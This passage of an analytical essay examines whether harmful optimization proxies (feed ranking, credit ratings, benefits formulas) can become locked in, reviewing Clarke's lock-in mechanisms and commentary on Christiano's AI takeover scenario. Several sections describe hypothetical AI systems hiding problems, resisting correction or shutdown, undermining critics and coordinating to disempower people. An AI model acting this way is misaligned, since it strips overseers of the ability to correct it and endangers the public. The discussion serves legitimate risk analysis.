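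A related experiment kept the ranking but showed 23,377 Facebook users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that this change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including belief in false claims.

These results seemed to show that ranking matters little for people's politics. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching ranking off might miss effects that had already taken hold. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effects of turning ranking on as well as off.

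Turning the ranking on moved opinions modestly to the right. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning the ranking off had no comparable effect, even though that comparison involved about three times as many people.

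Part of the explanation seems to be that people who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts they will still see if they go back to a chronological feed. Suppose a woman follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, and the algorithm leads her to follow ten activists who each post five times a day. If she then turns the ranking off, the activists' posts will still make up a third of her feed. This could also explain why the Meta experiment found no effect, since its participants had already been using ranked feeds.

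However, the people given a ranked feed in this experiment had previously chosen not to use one, so they may react differently from other users. The result is also weaker evidence about engagement as a proxy than it first appears, because a move to the right is no more harmful in itself than a move to the left, and because, as Gauthier and colleagues note, the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership does not fully explain the result. The experiment found no change in party loyalty or affective polarisation.

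Another experiment on X, published in 2025, did affect polarisation. The researchers kept the ranking but used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. This is a better test of what such posts do than switching to a chronological feed, which changes many things at once and, in the Meta experiment, increased untrustworthy content.

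People who leave a platform may change more. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which users who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (2024), Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues asked users to deactivate Facebook during the 2022 French presidential election, and found that they felt better but knew less about politics. Deactivation removes friends' messages and news along with the ranking, so these studies don't isolate the effect of ranking.

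### What a trial on individuals can miss

None of the effects measured in these trials amounts to severe harm. But trials that change the feeds of a few thousand people can't detect some of the effects that worry critics most. The main ones are what Milli and colleagues call "general equilibrium" effects, in which ranking changes what people post.

Suppose the Polish party's estimate was right, and the new formula raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. If researchers then gave half of its followers a chronological feed, both groups would be following a party whose posts were now 80% negative. The trial might find no difference between the groups, even though ranking had made the party's campaign much more negative for everyone.

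A trial can also miss rare effects. If ranking made one user in 10,000 willing to join in violence, a trial with 5,000 participants would probably include no such person, but Myanmar's 18 million Facebook users would include 1,800.

Such effects may still be small or nonexistent. Milli and colleagues point out that several studies looked for lasting changes in users' beliefs and found none. A society may also react in ways that offset the damage, for instance if voters tire of constant attacks and stop rewarding them.

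Comparing whole countries would get closer to an answer. By September 2018 Facebook was using a different balance of MSI and video in 11 countries, so it had some of the variation such a comparison needs. But it had begun these adjustments because MSI was reducing daily use in India. If countries where usage was falling also differed in their politics, a simple comparison would mislead. A company could avoid this by choosing at random which regions get a new formula first. It could then track what local newspapers and parties post, as well as what users believe.

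### Better measures of what people value

YouTube has changed its proxy more than once. It originally favoured videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles. In 2012 it began to favour watch time, because people who click on a misleading title usually leave quickly. But people can spend an hour on videos they later wish they had skipped. YouTube therefore began asking samples of viewers to rate what they had watched, and trained models to predict the ratings other viewers would have given.

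The public evidence that these changes helped is thin. In 2019 YouTube also began to recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. It reported that Americans spent on average 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to. This is YouTube's own figure, and it measures what people watched, which may differ from what they valued or came to believe. The size of the original problem is also uncertain. Milli and colleagues cite research in which viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers towards extremism step by step.

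Their own study gives more direct evidence about surveys. They took the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated and built a new feed from the ten the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than the one Twitter's ranking produced.

It also had a drawback. The feed contained less hostility mainly because it left out tweets from the other side, including their attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks *on* the other side were about as common as before. Some people evidently want to read insults aimed at their opponents and will say so when asked. A satisfaction survey can therefore be a poor proxy for what is good for society even when it is a good proxy for what each user wants.

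The researchers also tested a small change to how the feed broke ties. Participants could only answer "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied, and the first version ordered tied tweets at random. When ties instead favoured tweets without hostility, the feed contained much less hostile content and did not show people more from their own side. The researchers had only twenty tweets per person to rank, and about half came from Twitter's engagement ranking. A platform could choose from far more, but it rarely knows what users would say about a post, because most users never answer a survey.

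## Whether a bad proxy can be removed once society depends on it

Managers at Facebook and YouTube could change the ranking formulas whenever they chose, and sometimes did. People who fear a gradual loss of control think that eventually nobody may be able to make such a change, even after seeing the harm. Christiano's *What failure looks like* assumes this more than it explains it, and in 2020 Clarke tried to explain it.

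He assumes a world in which AI runs a very large share of the economy and people know how to make it pursue easily measured goals but not the goals they really have. He asks why people who can see this ending badly would fail to stop it.

### Five mechanisms

*Short-term incentives* are the first obstacle to removing a bad proxy. Suppose a police chief learns that her department's software sends patrols to the wrong places. Replacing it with trained staff would cost money, and her recorded crime figures might get worse while those of neighbouring departments improved. Every department might gain if they all stopped using the software together, but each does better by continuing to use it.

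*Regulatory capture* means that people who profit from a proxy use their money and influence to protect it. Clarke gives the example of Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when officials were considering new rules for the company.

It can be hard to tell whether anything is wrong, because people may really be better off for a while. The measures that AI systems optimize will all be improving, so anyone who thinks the world is fine can point to a chart, while those who disagree may have only a vague feeling that life is worse than it could be. People are unlikely to agree on a joint solution if they can't agree that there is a problem.

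To explain *dependency and deskilling*, Clarke imagines research showing that electricity will eventually make the future worse. He expects people would modify the network and try to discredit the research, but would not give up electricity, because that would badly destabilise society. Dependence on AI could go further. If AI systems replaced most doctors and lawyers, countries would probably close most of their medical and law schools to save money, and after a while few people would have the skills to take the work back.

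The remaining mechanism is *opposition by the AI systems themselves*. They might hide the problem, since a system that raises reported satisfaction also makes dissatisfaction harder to notice. Or they might resist correction directly, because switching them off would lower the figures they pursue. Clarke thinks the systems' generality matters a great deal here. A specialised police system that minimises complaints before the end of each day would not run a long campaign to persuade the public that complaining is useless, but it might better protect people who don't complain. A more general system could cut funding for research into better AI, or undermine the leaders of a campaign against it.

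According to Clarke, people keep handing work to these systems because of incentives, capture and ambiguity, while dependency and opposition make the result permanent. In a comment, Rohin Shah agreed that dependency and opposition were his main reasons for expecting lock-in.

### Climate, farming and New Zealand

Clarke looked for cases in which the same mechanisms had already operated. One is climate change, where short-term incentives, capture and ambiguity delayed a response until some damage was irreversible. Electricity companies that gave up fossil fuels early would have lost business to those that did not. Five oil companies had spent €251 million since 2010 lobbying the European Union, and scientists did not reach a consensus on human responsibility until the 1990s. But Clarke points out that the irreversible part is physical. Carbon dioxide stays in the air after a government changes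 its policy, whereas a benefits formula stops producing new debts the day an agency drops it.

Farming is a better comparison. It arguably made life worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, harder physical work and a poorer diet, although researchers dispute some of the evidence from skeletons. Farming communities grew larger than groups of hunter-gatherers and displaced them, so each group had reason to farm. After a few generations, a community had too many people to feed by hunting and gathering, and had probably lost some of the necessary skills. Nobody planned this outcome, and no intelligent system opposed a return to the earlier way of life. Farming is Clarke's best evidence that incentives and dependency alone can stop a society from abandoning a whole way of life. It is weaker evidence of a permanent catastrophe, because farming also made possible the wealth and medicine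 that later improved people's lives.

His closest analogy is the British colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. They traded land for metal tools and guns, and each tribe had good reason to, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once established, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars, and by 1872 they had substantial control over the country's future.

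Shah found the comparison surprisingly apt. It closely fits a loss of control to general, power-seeking AI, since the British could plan across every area of life and wanted the land for themselves. But it gives little support to the idea that narrow systems could cause a similar loss of control. If the Māori had faced only a bad pricing formula for land, they could have stopped selling when they saw the harm.

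### Whether lock-in needs AI that seeks power

The forum commenter Mau objected that none of Clarke's mechanisms could plausibly cause an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI without depending on the AI seeking power. In Mau's view, opposition by AI systems clearly depends on power-seeking. Short-term incentives and ambiguity cause trouble today, but Mau saw no reason to expect them to get much worse over hundreds of years without power-seeking AI. Capture, Mau argued, is a worry about the people who control AI, and making AI obey its operators would not solve it.

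Mau's answer on dependency is the most useful. A society that can't live without AI may still be able to correct it. People couldn't easily ban social media, but YouTube stayed just as popular after it switched from maximising clicks to using viewers' feedback. The electricity example doesn't show that dependence prevents correction either, because a country that can't give up electricity can still replace its coal plants.

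One respondent accepted the main point, but regarded the catastrophic versions of Christiano's scenario as a form of misaligned power-seeking, which they thought was the main way the problem would become locked in. Without power-seeking, pursuing what is measurable might still stop people from using AI to improve government, but the respondent considered that a missed opportunity, comparable to the failures of an education system.

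*Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, reads Christiano's later comments as suggesting that he had power-seeking in mind. The survey deliberately examines a version of his scenario without power-seeking. It finds it less believable in that version that people would be unable to fix the problem, since they may be able to keep producing acceptable proxies if AI improves without a sudden jump. Christiano's later talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* also relies on AI systems that might be motivated to disempower people and might in effect coordinate to do so.

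Mau's objection is strong, but stronger against some mechanisms than others. History supports it in the case of short-term incentives. Makers of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer had the same reasons to carry on as oil companies do, yet governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase the chemicals out, helped by the arrival of substitutes. However, an obstacle can cause permanent harm without lasting for centuries, if it lasts until people have lost something they can't get back, as it did for the Māori. Anyone who argues that a bad proxy can become locked in therefore has to identify what people would lose during the delay.

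On capture, Mau answers a narrower question than the one at issue here. Alignment researchers may reasonably set aside harm done by a company that knows what it wants. But if a company used narrow software and good lobbyists to keep a harmful proxy in place forever, the harm would still be permanent and would not have required general AI. Keeping it in place forever would be difficult, however, because companies fail, governments fall, and a narrow system gives its owner no obvious way to prevent either.

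Ambiguity about whether a proxy is bad tends to end when people who know the truth can speak. US police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and officers' activity, and it also informs decisions about promotion and pay. Clarke, drawing on a podcast, reports that in one year New York's recorded crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40%. The manipulation of the figures came out partly because officers talked. Clarke worries that software that interfered with its own measurements would be harder to catch. That could prolong the ambiguity, though an independent survey of residents might still end it.

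Even AI systems that seek influence might not act together. Commenting on Christiano's post, Richard Ngo suggested that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. He thought coordination would be difficult for systems about as powerful as companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. Wei Dai replied that strong coordination might be unnecessary, since many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the same period without it.

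The best candidate for meeting both of Mau's conditions is a scenario by the researcher Andrew Critch, which *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises. Companies automate management, then engineering, then nearly everything else, because those that refuse go out of business. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and sell people very cheap goods. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, but can't stop the companies because they depend on them for basic needs and the companies are well defended. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

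In this scenario, no single system has to seek power, and it does not matter which company automates first. But either people or the AI must defend the companies against governments that want to close them. If people do, they are defending firms that will kill them too. If the AI does, it is resisting correction, which brings back most of what Mau says the argument needs. The scenario also requires AI that can replace nearly all human workers, and such AI is not narrow.

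### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit ratings are a test case for how hard it is to remove a bad proxy that a whole economy depends on. A rating is a grade, such as AAA, that a private agency gives a bond to indicate how likely the borrower is to repay. American regulators wrote these grades into their rules over several decades. From 1975, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission used them to decide how much capital brokers had to hold against their bonds.

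Bank rules later created a strong incentive to obtain high ratings. From 2002, an American bank generally needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of mortgage securities with one of the top two grades. With $8 of capital, it could hold $200 of home loans or $500 of highly rated securities backed by similar loans.

Banks made these securities by pooling mortgages and dividing the pool into layers. Suppose a pool contains $100 million of loans, and investors in the bottom $20 million take all losses until their money is gone. If 10% of the loans default and each defaulted loan loses half its value, the pool loses $5 million and the top layer loses nothing. If house prices fall everywhere and half the loans default, the pool loses $25 million, and $5 million of that falls on the supposedly safe top layer. The rating depended heavily on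 how likely so many borrowers were to default together, and the available records came mostly from years when house prices were rising.

The banks also chose which agency to pay for a rating, and could adjust a pool until it just met the standard for the grade they wanted, so the failure was adversarial as well as extremal. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2011) states that Moody's gave its top grade, AAA, to an average of 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of that year's AAA mortgage securities, and cut 73% to junk, the range of grades for risky bonds.

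The Commission estimated that American households lost nearly $11 trillion in wealth in the crisis and that about four million families had lost their homes by the time it reported. It called the rating agencies "key enablers" of the meltdown, though four of its ten members dissented from the report. Lax lending and heavy borrowing by banks also contributed, so ratings can't account for all of this damage. Still, they were an important part of the crisis, which clearly belongs at the level of damage to a whole society that the society can repair.

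Credit ratings were only partly automated, since the agencies used statistical models but committees set the grades. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 bundles of securities and found that a leading agency often went beyond its main model, enlarging the share that received the top grade. Bundles with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Once a grade was set, a fixed rule automatically turned it into a capital requirement without anyone looking at the loans. The case is good evidence that a proxy can do severe harm without any artificial intelligence, but much weaker evidence about software that makes decisions by itself.

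Four of Clarke's five mechanisms operated before the crash. A rating agency that applied stricter standards risked losing customers to its competitors. Banks and agencies profited from the arrangement, so they had a strong incentive to defend it. The ratings looked accurate while house prices rose, and regulators had no replacement ready. The fifth mechanism, opposition by an AI system, was absent, and the proxy did not prove permanent.

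In 2010 Congress ordered federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. Bank regulators replaced them in 2013, using a formula for mortgage securities that accounts for how many of the underlying loans are in trouble. The Securities and Exchange Commission was still removing references in 2023. Other countries have done less. International banking standards let banks use ratings where national law allows it, and European Union rules still permit their use. Regulators have therefore removed the proxy in some places and kept it in others, with more supervision of the rating agencies.

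Replacing a proxy can also benefit the industry it is meant to restrain. Soon after the crash, American insurance regulators stopped using ratings for mortgage securities and hired outside firms to estimate losses instead. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, found that the new estimates predicted losses better than ratings did. But the accompanying rules cut the capital insurers had to hold against these securities to under $4 billion by 2012, compared with the roughly $19 billion the old system would have required.

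### What people forget when software helps

Mau's distinction between depending on a system and being unable to correct it assumes that enough people will still know how the work should be done. The best-known recent evidence against that assumption comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after (95% confidence interval for the drop: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).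 All 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop can't be attributed to trainees.

The study does not establish that AI weakened the doctors' skills. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the change, so the later patients may have had fewer growths. The later period also included 734 examinations with AI, for a total of 1,382 compared with 795 before, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, which suggests that something besides lost skill had changed. Three months of data also cannot show whether the doctors would recover with practice.

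In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly still good, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Noticing that a proxy has gone wrong is more like recognising a failed instrument than flying by hand, so workers could stay competent at their tasks and still lose the ability to tell when a proxy needs correcting.

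People can relearn lost skills, though. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an organisation that stopped using a program for managing fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. How much its staff had forgotten became clear only after the program was gone, and they had to relearn the work.

Relearning a whole profession could take a generation. Suppose a country needs 10,000 surgeons, has let them all retire, and can train 400 a year. Replacing them would take 25 years, plus the time needed to train the first group. That delay would be terrible if the country's surgical software had begun to harm patients. But the loss would be permanent only if something also stopped the country from reopening its medical schools, and dependency alone does not explain what would stop it.

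### How long corrections have taken

The table compares five proxies that people eventually dropped or changed. It shows the number of years from an organisation's first use of each proxy to the first major correction, which in most cases came well before victims received compensation.

| Case | In use from | First major correction | Time | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's MiDAS | 2013 | Automatic fraud findings ended, 2015 | About 2 years | Lawsuits and outside scrutiny |
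| Facebook's MSI formula | 2018 | Reshare boost cut for health and civic posts, 2020 | About 2 years | Facebook's own researchers |
| Robodebt | 2015 | Debts based only on averaging ended, 2019 | About 4 years | A court challenge |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 | Government decided to compensate parents, 2020 | About 7 years | Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament |
| Ratings in US bank capital rules for mortgage securities | 2002 | Regulators replaced ratings, 2013 | About 11 years | The financial crisis |

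In four of the five cases, a disaster or outside pressure forced the change. Facebook's researchers found the problem themselves, but the company accepted only part of their remedy. These cases fit Mau's view that deployed systems are technically easy to change, but they also show that this helps little while the people in charge don't want to change them.

The table can't show how often people fail to correct a bad proxy, because an uncorrected proxy has no correction date. Some harmful proxies may still be in use because no journalist or lawyer has noticed them.

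Two to eleven years is fast enough to prevent permanent harm only if the harm builds up slowly. Clarke expects advanced AI to make the world change much faster, leaving less time to respond. But he notes that speed can also help, because people may ignore warnings when change is too slow, and they might have acted sooner on climate change if its effects had appeared more quickly. If change is too fast, though, the first warning may itself be the catastrophe. On balance he guesses that faster change is worse, since institutions move slowly even when alarmed. He therefore suggests describing likely early warnings in advance, so that people recognise them.

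### Whether there is a stable middle

Carl Shulman objected to Christiano's post, arguing that a society can't stay half in control for long because people will either use fairly well-aligned AI to repair the damage or lose nearly all the power they have left. He allowed for one kind of mixed outcome, in which AI systems might take over the United States and China, for example, while Japan's AI and robot army remained under human control, and both kinds of state might survive side by side.

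Another commenter, SoerenMind, agreed that one extreme or the other was likely in the end, but doubted that people could easily recover by asking partly aligned systems to solve alignment, since those systems might aim at the wrong target. The plan would work best if people could check the answers, but in that case supervising AI would have been fairly easy to begin with.

Credit ratings don't fit Shulman's pattern. American regulators kept the power to correct the proxy but used it late and incompletely. For insurance, they adopted a better measure but weakened the protection it was supposed to provide. Fifteen years after the crash, they had neither fully repaired the system nor lost control of it. Shulman was writing about AI capable enough to speed up both recovery and takeover, so ratings don't refute his claim about such AI. But they do suggest that, with narrow systems, a society can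 rely for decades on a proxy that people know is flawed and only partly control.

It is also uncertain how bad a permanent middle would be. Clarke lists possibilities ranging from slow extinction to a world much better than today's. In that better world, people corrected the proxies along the way and got much of what they value, but still missed most of what the future could have offered. In another, people have cured disease and ageing but spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual worlds. He thinks Christiano had something milder in mind, where people are better off than now but hold only a small share of influence, and he doesn't see why that outcome is the most likely.

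A narrow proxy could probably cause permanent harm only if it reached the institutions that correct other proxies. The court that heard the challenge to Robodebt and the Congress that passed a law about credit ratings did not rely on those proxies to make their decisions. Suppose a government judged its courts by how many cases they closed each day and let software settle most of them. Someone wrongly accused by one automated system would then have to appeal to another, whose target favored dismissing the appeal quickly. This could happen without either program seeking power or understanding the purpose of a court. But a minister could still change the target, and voters could replace the minister, unless similar proxies had also come to control elections and the press.
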